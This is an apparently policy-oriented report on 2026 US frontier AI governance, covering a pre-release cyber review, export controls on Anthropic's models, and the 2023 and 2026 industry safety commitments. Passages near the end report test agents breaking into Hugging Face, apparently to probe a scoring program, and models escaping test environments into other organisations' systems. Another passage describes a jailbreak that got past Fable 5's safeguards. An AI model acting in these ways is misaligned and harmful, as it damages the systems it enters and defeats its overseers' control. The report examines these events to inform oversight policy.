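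De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that security review before release is "reasonable in principle". She asks for much less than full disclosure, and nothing she requests would reveal a test question. She points out that export rules have long used public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. The government could likewise publish the kinds of hacking ability that bring a model under review. She also wants yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long it took and what it decided.

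Secrecy also makes the NSA's mistakes harder to find. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes outside assessors from federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers. The agencies would still make the final decision. The proposal is practical, but these centres work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the government.

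### Is the review really voluntary?

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its newest models, and later that month OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, concludes that the framework is voluntary "in name only". *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, comes to a similar conclusion. Its author had argued when Trump signed the order that it really set up an involuntary approval system, and he took the events of June as proof.

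The administration can point to section 3(c). Just Security adds that the courts would quickly stop any permit system that had no statute behind it. But section 3(c) only limits what section 3 authorises, and section 5 preserves the powers agencies have under other laws, including export laws. A company that declines a review therefore breaks no rule in the order, but it has to consider what the Commerce Department might do next. Revoking the order would not remove that pressure, because it comes from the agencies' powers under those other laws.

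The strongest evidence for the critics' case is what companies have done. OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 and Anthropic apparently kept a model from British testers, both after requests that seem to have had no legal force. The case is weaker on motive, because the Center for American Progress itself says the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and a company might accept a request because it shares the government's worry about hacking. The White House has also sent mixed signals. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) interprets the September accord with six companies as a step in the other direction, towards what Trump called "self-policing".

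### Who gets early access

Early access is valuable because a bank that gets a covered model a month before its competitors can repair its systems first, and a software company can start building products on it sooner. About 100 organisations had such access by early August, according to De Mooy, and the government had published no criteria for choosing them. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* who had access to the framework itself.

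In the Center for American Progress article, Conner warned that officials could secretly give a new model to the Republican National Committee and not to the Democrats before an election, or hold up one company's model while approving a competitor's. The James Madison Institute, which favours free markets, fears that a president could demand concessions from companies that need approval to earn money from a model, and that these could eventually include limits on speech.

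The critics are warning about what could happen, and none names an organisation that officials turned down for political reasons. If partners come from customer lists, as the government says, crude political favouritism is somewhat less likely, because a company would first have to submit the favoured organisation's name. But relying on these lists excludes hospitals and research groups that buy nothing from OpenAI or Anthropic, however much they need the model.

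Developers of open-source models have a similar complaint. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that White House officials largely left them out when previewing the framework, and that groups on both left and right want it published. Nvidia's presence on 4 August gave open models one powerful advocate. A small developer still cannot tell whether to offer its next model for review, and it will be at a disadvantage if its larger competitors already know.

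As a remedy, the Federation of American Scientists suggests that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish criteria based on what an organisation does. A water utility or a maker of hospital software could then check whether it qualifies without seeing the names of other organisations.

### Why only hacking?

A model that could help someone make a nerve agent but was poor at hacking would not count as a covered frontier model. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a shift from AI safety, such as making models follow human values, to security against threats such as cyberattacks. It also warns that narrow criteria could leave gaps. Misuse outside those criteria is already a practical concern. In September Anthropic reported that it had shut down several possible attempts by scientists to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons.

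The limited scope has a practical justification, though, because a month's early access is enough time to fix many software flaws but too little to develop defences against a biological weapon. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, still covers biological and chemical weapons under its own agreements, but those tests are voluntary too. Days after Trump signed the order, his administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its assessments, according to De Mooy.

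### Too long or too short?

Companies thought 90 days was too long, and a 30-day wait can still hurt a company when a competitor is about to release a similar model. The wait does less harm if the government reviews the model while the company runs its own tests. OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6 lasted about two weeks. The Congressional Research Service raises the opposite concern, that 30 days may be too short to identify the risks.

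The administration argues that it can have both speed and security. In the order, Trump promised to ensure that "the best and most secure technology is deployed rapidly" against threats, and the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) likewise presents innovation and stronger defences as goals of the same policy. The argument is plausible when officials finish on time and the partners repair their systems during the wait.

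The order doesn't specify when the 30 days start, whether officials can ask for more time, or what happens when the period ends. De Mooy proposes a fixed maximum, after which the developer may release the model unless the government names a legal power to stop it and gives its reasons. Developers can in theory already do this, because the review is voluntary, but a written rule would let them do so without guessing how the government will react.

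## How have export controls and procurement powers been used to restrict models?

In January 2025, Biden's Commerce Department wrote a public rule to control model weights, but Trump's officials dropped it before companies had to comply. In February 2026, the Defense Department used its power over military suppliers against Anthropic. In June, the Commerce Department cut off Anthropic's newest models without a new executive order, because Congress had already given it power over exports.

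### Export control by rule and by letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the Commerce Department's main authority over exports with both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations, which cover technology as well as goods. A company can export technology without sending anything abroad. If an American firm gives controlled technology to a Brazilian engineer on a work visa in California, the law treats this as an export to Brazil, known as a "deemed export".

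The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually controls an item by publishing a rule that adds it to a list. It can also send a company an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells the company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The letter takes effect at once, without public comment. BIS has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, often before issuing a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

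The State, Defense and Energy Departments review applications for export licences, but an is-informed letter does not need their approval. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, confirmed this to a House committee in July 2026, as S&P Global (2026) reported.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office. Much of it concerned advanced chips, but it also added entry 4E091 to the export control list, covering the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) warned that more capable models could help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons, support powerful cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said in the BIS announcement that the rule would keep the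 infrastructure for training frontier models in the United States and closely allied countries.

The control on weights had wide exceptions. Companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could send closed weights to almost any country not under an arms embargo, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The rule exempted open-weight models, and it also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open ones, even if their developers had used more than 10^26 operations to train them.

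BIS judged that, for the time being, the benefits of letting developers publish weights outweighed the risks, partly because the best open models were behind the best closed ones. The exemption for closed models weaker than the best open ones follows from this, since a licence requirement achieves little if a foreign buyer can download an equally good model for free. The exemption also meant that the control would loosen as open models improved, whoever made them. If a Chinese company published a model better than some closed American ones, the developers of those American models could export the weights without a licence.

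Because of the exemption for published weights, an American company would have needed a licence to send the closed weights of its most capable model to one customer in China, but not to publish the same weights for everyone in China to download. BIS was relying on developers to keep their most valuable models closed for commercial reasons.

Trump's Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025 that it would withdraw the AI Diffusion Rule, two days before companies had to start complying. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said the main reason was that the new requirements would have stifled American innovation, and added that they would have harmed diplomatic relations. BIS said it would not enforce the rule while it completed the formal repeal, according to the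 law firm Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* (2025).

Commerce therefore had no working entry for model weights on its export control list when it wanted to stop Anthropic's models thirteen months later. The old entry would have helped little anyway, because it covered copies of the weights, which Anthropic's customers never receive.

### What Commerce ordered on 12 June 2026

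Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They shared the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards against hacking and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners for defensive security work.

Three days later, Anthropic received an "is-informed" letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before the company exported either model to any country or gave it to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times. The requirement also covered foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, unless they were permanent residents. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and set no end date.

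Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50, part of the 2018 Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick did not explain how Fable 5 or Mythos 5 created that risk.

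Americans could legally have kept using both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it was complying but disagreed with the recall of a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

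| Date | What happened | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | Open to the public | Open to selected partners |
| 12 June | Commerce requires licences | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| 26 June | Commerce exempts a list of organisations | Still off | Back for a set of US organisations |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls | Off until the next day | Back for the same organisations, with wider access under discussion |
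| 1 July | Anthropic restores access | Back worldwide | Back |

Accounts of the shutdown give its length as 18 or 19 days, depending on the end date they use. The export controls lasted 18 days, from 12 to 30 June, and the public went without Fable 5 for 19 days, until 1 July. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) gives 18 days and says public access returned on 30 June, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says it returned on 1 July.

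### The evidence against Fable 5

The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. When they used it, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

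David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, gave the fullest public account of the government's case, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises. Sacks said that the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" operable, and that Anthropic had refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He described the export controls as a last resort.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and the flaws minor. In its tests, several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could reproduce the exploit code, even its own much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. These were the company's own tests, but Commerce published no evidence at the time to contradict them. The results are a good response to the Amazon report, but they do less to address the underlying worry that someone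 who finds a harmless gap in the safeguards may later find a dangerous one. Anthropic itself expects someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities.

The government had also examined Fable 5 before its release. A person close to the company said officials had approved the launch, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. At the July hearing, Representative Pramila Jayapal asked Kessler about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House before the letter. Kessler said the letter was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". He said such assessments were the job of CAISI, the department's testing centre. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers have since tested both the old and the new safeguards and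 agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". Kessler's and Anthropic's accounts can both be true, because strong safeguards may still be too weak for a model this good at hacking, but Commerce never said how strong they had to be.

### How the shutdown ended

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June. The company then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks suspicious ones. It stops the technique described in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

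On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that safeguards were now good enough for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. His second letter dropped the licence requirement for a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He kept the right to change the requirements again "should circumstances change", according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

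Commerce lifted the remaining controls four days later. Anthropic announced that it would give the government expanded early access to important new models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. It also promised to work towards a voluntary industry standard. The law firm Spencer Fane notes in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* that the precise terms Anthropic agreed with the government remain secret and that the final letter gives no criteria for reimposing the controls. The letter also does not promise Anthropic notice, a hearing or an appeal if Commerce reimposes them.

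### Is using a model an export?

The letter is legally weakest in treating the use of a model as receiving an export. BIS told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software over the internet is not an export if they receive neither the technology nor the source code. Those opinions were still on its website in June 2026. That January, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access to restricted American technology. The bill would hardly be necessary if BIS already had that power.

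Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* makes a similar argument from the text of the regulations. A deemed export requires the "release" of technology or source code to a foreigner, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access is not a release. Someone who asks Fable 5 to write a letter sees the letter but not the weights or the code.

Commerce could reply that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing. But the regulations already address a similar case. Giving a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable version of a program is not a deemed export, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

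Rozenshtein suggests that some of a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology, such as instructions for building hacking tools that already need an export licence. This theory would help the government more, but it would support blocking certain answers, whereas Lutnick restricted the models as a whole. To justify that, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous answers.

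The case for controlling weights is much stronger, because anyone who has them can run the model. But for a closed model, controlling them would mainly affect the developer's foreign employees, some of whom might be needed to repair the model's safeguards.

The second ground, the rule on military intelligence, concerns particular countries, but Lutnick's order applied worldwide, including to civilians in Canada. Mayer Brown thinks the reported hacking abilities give some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but knows of no precedent for a worldwide ban on those grounds. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four members of the House, two from each party, put twelve questions to Lutnick and requested answers by 26 June. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the steps in the 2018 Act for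 identifying an emerging technology, which include public notice.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order cancelled. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the court may have nothing left to decide. The legal question would then stay open until Commerce sends another letter.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the same day that Lutnick partly lifted the restrictions on Mythos 5. At first, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 only to a short list of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It said officials had asked for the limited release, which it called a "short-term step" while it worked with them on "a repeatable process for future model releases". The limits lasted about two weeks.

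Commerce is not known to have sent OpenAI a letter like the one it sent Anthropic, but OpenAI had just seen the department shut down a competitor's best models within hours. In July, Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler how the government could make the next company cooperate with a voluntary framework. Kessler answered that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of ...". OpenAI described the limited release as the best route to a wider one.

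### The supply-chain-risk designation

The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic began over contract terms. Anthropic had supplied Claude to the military since 2025, but it refused to let the department use the model for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human control. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted Claude available for every lawful purpose. When Anthropic kept both restrictions, he declared the company a supply-chain risk in February 2026, and Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products.

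Section 3252 of Title 10 lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from contracts for national security systems if an adversary might use its products to sabotage or spy on those systems. He must first find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and he must notify Congress. Section 4713 of Title 41 gives heads of agencies a similar power. Neither statute lets the government stop a company from selling to the public. Hegseth nevertheless announced at first that military contractors could do no business with Anthropic, which goes well beyond excluding it from certain contracts.

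The department argued that a company that decides how the military may use its software could withdraw or alter it during an operation. Commanders have reason to worry about this, but the department could have addressed it by choosing another supplier, and a company that openly refuses a contract term is not behaving like a saboteur. Rozenshtein calls the designation "legally dubious" and thinks the export order had the more plausible legal framework.

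In March Anthropic sued in two courts, because the two statutes provide for different kinds of review. On 26 March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the designation under the first statute, along with Trump's instruction to other agencies. She found that the government had probably punished Anthropic for its public criticism, which would violate the First Amendment. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation under the second statute while it considered the case. Neither court had finally decided whether the designation was lawful, and in mid-June Rozenshtein described Anthropic as still fighting it.

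Some observers were suspicious of the June order because of the earlier dispute. Hegseth celebrated the export controls as proof that he had been right to remove Anthropic from the Pentagon, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. This is evidence of hostility in the Defense Department, but Lutnick runs the Commerce Department, and the Amazon report gave him a separate reason to act. His department also lifted the controls within three weeks. By September he was telling an interviewer, "We trust Anthropic," as Axios' *Lutnick* (2026) reported, though that did not settle the Defense Department's case.

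### Speed against published criteria

An is-informed letter lets the government act within hours, while a regulation can take months. That speed matters when a model is already public and criminals may be learning how to misuse it. Just Security accepts that, without broader safety rules, Commerce may have no option but to issue private orders to individual companies. Kessler expects the government to write more rules on frontier releases, but he told the committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

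The shutdown also set back security work, because the partners using Mythos 5 to find and repair flaws lost it for two weeks. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Rasser objects that the government has no standard way to assess such a problem and no proportionate remedies between doing nothing and shutting a model down. Commerce could, for example, have given Anthropic a few days to block the reported technique while the model stayed online. Sacks claims that officials first asked for a repair, but without a published record outsiders cannot check what the officials asked for or how long they gave the company.

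The episode gave other developers little guidance on how to avoid the same treatment. In September, Lutnick explained his trust in Anthropic by saying, "They've done what we asked." Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that officials were making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement.

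Anthropic said that officials should be able to block an unsafe release through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". De Mooy would require officials to give the developer a written explanation, with secret details removed, and let it appeal to a different part of the government. These requirements need not slow the first response, since an appeal could follow an emergency order.

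BIS's existing rules include a holding category, 0Y521, for technologies it wants to control before it has settled on a permanent list entry. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could use this category to describe the hacking abilities that concern it, so that every developer would know which models might need a licence.

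## What do the voluntary commitments of 2023 and 2026 bind companies to?

Presidents of both parties have also asked AI companies to make safety promises in public. Joe Biden obtained one set in July 2023, three months before he signed the 2023 order, and Donald Trump obtained another in September 2026. Neither document creates a legal duty or sets a penalty for breaking the promises. They can still have legal consequences, because regulators, customers and courts may hold a company to what it has said.

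### The eight commitments of July 2023

Seven companies made the first promises on 21 July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments:

1. Test models, with help from outside experts, for dangers such as hacking, weapons development and self-copying.
2. Work towards sharing information about risks with other companies and governments.
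3. Protect unreleased model weights from hackers and disloyal staff.
4. Reward outsiders who report flaws.
5. Develop watermarks or other ways for people to recognise AI-generated sound and images.
6. Publish reports on the abilities, limits and safety tests of major new models.
7. Give priority to research on harms to society, such as bias and loss of privacy.
8. Develop AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

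Commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to those more powerful than any then on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-4. Taken literally, this let a company release a model slightly weaker than GPT-4 without testing it. Eight more companies joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The version they signed closed that gap by comparing each model with the same company's previous best. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024.

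The companies intended their commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues took effect. The Biden White House called them "only a first step" towards binding obligations. Trump's revocation of the 2023 order left them in place because they did not depend on it. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023) noted the day they were announced that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

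### How far companies kept their promises

A year later, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* found that most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. OpenAI rewarded people who found flaws in its software but excluded problems with its models. Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks from their reward schemes. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, though Meta said it tested for autonomous hacking, which could be a first step towards self-copying. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, told Transformer that the commitment on rewards was so loosely worded that even a scheme with such gaps "arguably complies".

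In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no criteria drawn from the eight commitments, using evidence the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined in September 2023.

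Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper's results section gives 22.9%, but by its own scores the average can be at most 21%, because the other five companies each met at most two of the three criteria.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through their agreements on pre-release testing.

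A low score in this study means that a company published no evidence, not that it broke its word. Only the sixth commitment required companies to publish anything, so a company could guard its weights well without saying how. Some scores are also too generous. The average for labelling AI-generated content was 92%, partly because companies that make no sound or image models passed automatically. All 16 companies described what their models could do, but they had good commercial reasons to do that anyway. The study therefore cannot show how much the promises changed companies' behaviour. Wang and colleagues mostly blame the White House for this, because it created no way to monitor the commitments.

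### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that during internal testing its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that the test had involved about 1,200 AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves). OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

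Other companies then disclosed incidents. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta also reported a model that reached beyond its test environment, and Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026) includes Google among these companies. By late September, some company leaders were calling for slower development.

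### The accord of 29 September 2026

Trump invited technology executives to lunch at the White House on 29 September and published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence afterwards. The text takes up one page, with the signatures on a second. It asks "every company that is training and deploying frontier models" to set up four layers of control:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. It looks for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and makes sure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
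2. **A checking team.** Staff inside the company check that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. **An external auditor.** An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. **A board committee.** Independent members of the company's board receive reports from the staff and the auditors, and make sure that the company deals with what they find.

The clause on hacking is a direct response to the summer's incidents. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes their promise to adopt the controls "regardless of whether this is required of companies".

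Six executives signed, along with Trump: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk. Sources differ on which company Musk signed for. Most September reports name xAI, Arnold & Porter names SpaceXAI, and reports of a White House statement in December name SpaceX. All three names refer to Musk's AI business, so the total is still six. Some confusion also comes from the much longer guest list. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella, AMD's Lisa Su and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended without signing. Microsoft and Amazon had both signed in 2023.

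The accord names no common auditor and no testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. A company could therefore meet the third layer with either a demanding evaluator or a lenient one, at least until the signatories agree on standards.

### The order that renamed AI

On the same day, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, the "super intelligence" order, which puts no duty on companies and does not mention the accord. It also says that the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the term "artificial intelligence". On 8 October, Trump posted that the White House considers anyone who uses it to be "THE ENEMY", though Arnold & Porter notes that he mentioned no penalty.

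The part of the order that could matter to companies is its request for a new legal definition of AI, which Trump's science adviser had to draft by 28 November. The adviser also had to say whether it should change, widen or replace the existing definition, and which other statutes Congress would need to amend. The order asks for a definition that reflects the abilities of "today's frontier systems". If Congress put a definition limited to such systems into existing laws, those laws might no longer cover simpler software, such as a program that sorts benefit claims. The adviser must send the proposal to the president, but the order does not require anyone to publish it.

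### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Crowell & Moring describes it as an interagency body, meaning its members are officials who keep their existing jobs. No statute backs the Force, so it can coordinate agencies but has no more power over a company than they already have. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, the Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

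Four officials lead it, with Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as chair. The others are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Defense Department's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office.

The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. This started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the Force asked the president's science advisers for a study of cyber threats, biological threats and the control of models. Clayton also became co-head of a working group on the accord.

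Michael's task is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about break-ins, jailbreaks and similar problems. That week the Force was already dealing with an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The Force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". But no one at the meeting discussed new laws or rules, so a company that reports late would break a federal rule only if an existing law or contract required the report.

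### What companies agreed to do by January 2027

The accord set no deadlines. Members of the Force agreed on some with the six companies when they met on 3 December, according to a White House statement reported by CNA, a Singapore news channel. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put its internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

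These dates make the accord easier to check, since anyone can ask a company on 1 January who its auditor is. But the companies are to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so an auditor could start work without knowing what standards the controls should meet. The reported milestones also don't include a date for the auditors' first findings.

| | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
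|---|---|---|
| Signatories | Seven companies, later 16 | Six companies |
| Dangers covered | Misuse, theft of weights, bias, loss of privacy, unlabelled AI content | Cyber, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems |
| Outside check | Experts who help test models | An auditor who assesses the company's controls |
| Role for the board | None | An independent committee |
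| Publication | Reports on major new models | None in the four layers |
| Deadlines | None | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |

Wang and colleagues recommend that such commitments be precise, fit each company's business and let the public verify them. The accord is more precise than the 2023 text because it calls for an external auditor, which a company either has or does not have. It fits the companies less well, since Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, made the same promises as OpenAI. It is also weaker than the 2023 text on public verification. Wang and colleagues suggest that six months after signing, companies publish a report on what they have done, which for the accord would mean late March 2027.

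### What can enforce a promise?

Reputation is the most immediate pressure, but it works only when outsiders can see whether a company has kept its promises. The 2023 scores suggest that companies disclose much more about what their models can do than about how they protect them. A board committee that received a bad audit report could keep it private without breaking the accord.

Consumer-protection law reaches further, because it forbids companies to deceive the public. The FTC, or plaintiffs suing under state law, could easily bring a case against a signatory that advertised an independent audit it never had. Proving that a company's controls were not "robust" would be harder, since the accord does not define the word. Ferguson's two roles could also affect enforcement. As a leader of the Force he will know which companies are falling behind, but he will also be helping to run a policy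 of asking companies to police themselves.

Arnold & Porter adds that the Securities and Exchange Commission could act if a listed company, such as Meta or Nvidia, misled investors by departing from its public commitment. The misstatement would have to be material, meaning important enough to affect an investor's decision. All these laws punish false statements, so a company can reduce its risk by promising less or, like Microsoft, by not signing the accord.

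Procurement could make the promises binding. If an agency wrote the four layers into a contract, a supplier that ignored them would be in breach, whether or not it had signed the accord. The government would have this remedy only against AI developers that sell to it. Large companies could demand the same terms from their own suppliers.

The accord might also affect lawsuits over accidents. In a negligence case, a court asks whether the defendant took the care a reasonable company would have taken. If an AI agent escaped from a test and shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital could cite the accord as evidence that the industry considers outside audits normal, even if the developer had not signed it. A developer with all four layers in place could cite the accord in its defence. Courts do not have to accept an industry's view of reasonable care, and the argument will be stronger if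 most developers adopt the controls. State laws that require audits could have a similar effect.

Competition law might lead companies to keep their shared standards general. Crowell & Moring warns that regular meetings to set standards could raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

### Warner's criticism and the administration's defence

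Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said on the day of the signing that companies were warning about their own technology and that Trump's response was to "rename it and tell the companies developing it to regulate themselves". Five days earlier, Warner had helped introduce a bill that would make developers give a federal safety board access to their most capable models, including the weights, at least 45 days before release. Companies that broke the board's standards could face penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *Warner Warns AI Risks ‘No Longer Theoretical’* (Gatz, 2026).

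Warner's objection is not simply partisan, since in 2023 he wrote to technology companies that the promises Biden had obtained "can be bolstered in key ways", as Graham reported in *Sen. Mark Warner urges tech companies to step up security*. In a Reuters interview published in The Straits Times, *'I'm not a doomer'*, he called talk of human extinction "over the top" but said he worried about AI agents taking over a bank or a water system.

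Trump called the accord "morally binding" and argued that the Justice Department and the FBI already regulate companies. Zuckerberg called the accord a start. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said in CBN's *Tech Leaders Agree to 'Self-Police' AI* that it brought "a new level of transparency and accountability" without legislation or a treaty that "could take years".

Sacks has a point about speed. The six companies agreed to outside audits within three months of the Hugging Face break-in, while Warner, who wanted Congress to pass safety standards by the end of the year, faced reluctant Republicans. Sacks's claim about transparency is weaker, because none of the four layers requires a company to show its audit to the public or the government. Trump's reliance on prosecutors is also poorly suited to the summer's incidents. Federal hacking law mostly punishes people who break in intentionally,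 and it is unclear who would have had that intention when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

Experience with the 2023 commitments supports Warner's case for outside checks. Companies kept many of their promises, but two years later nobody outside the companies could tell whether most of them were protecting their model weights. Chris Painter of METR told Transformer in 2024 that the country would eventually need "external assessments with teeth". The accord provides for such assessments, and Warner's bill would add penalties.

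## Can an executive order displace state AI laws, and would an act of Congress last longer?

After Trump revoked the 2023 order, several states put their own duties on frontier developers. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53 in September 2025, eight months after the federal reporting duty ended, and the law uses the same compute threshold as that duty, 10^26 operations. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act that December. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the Illinois legislature had also passed a frontier safety bill, SB 315, by early June 2026.

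Trump wants one light national standard instead of state AI laws. On 11 December 2025 he signed an order targeting those laws, but only Congress can replace them with a national standard, and it had not done so by early December 2026.

### What California and New York require

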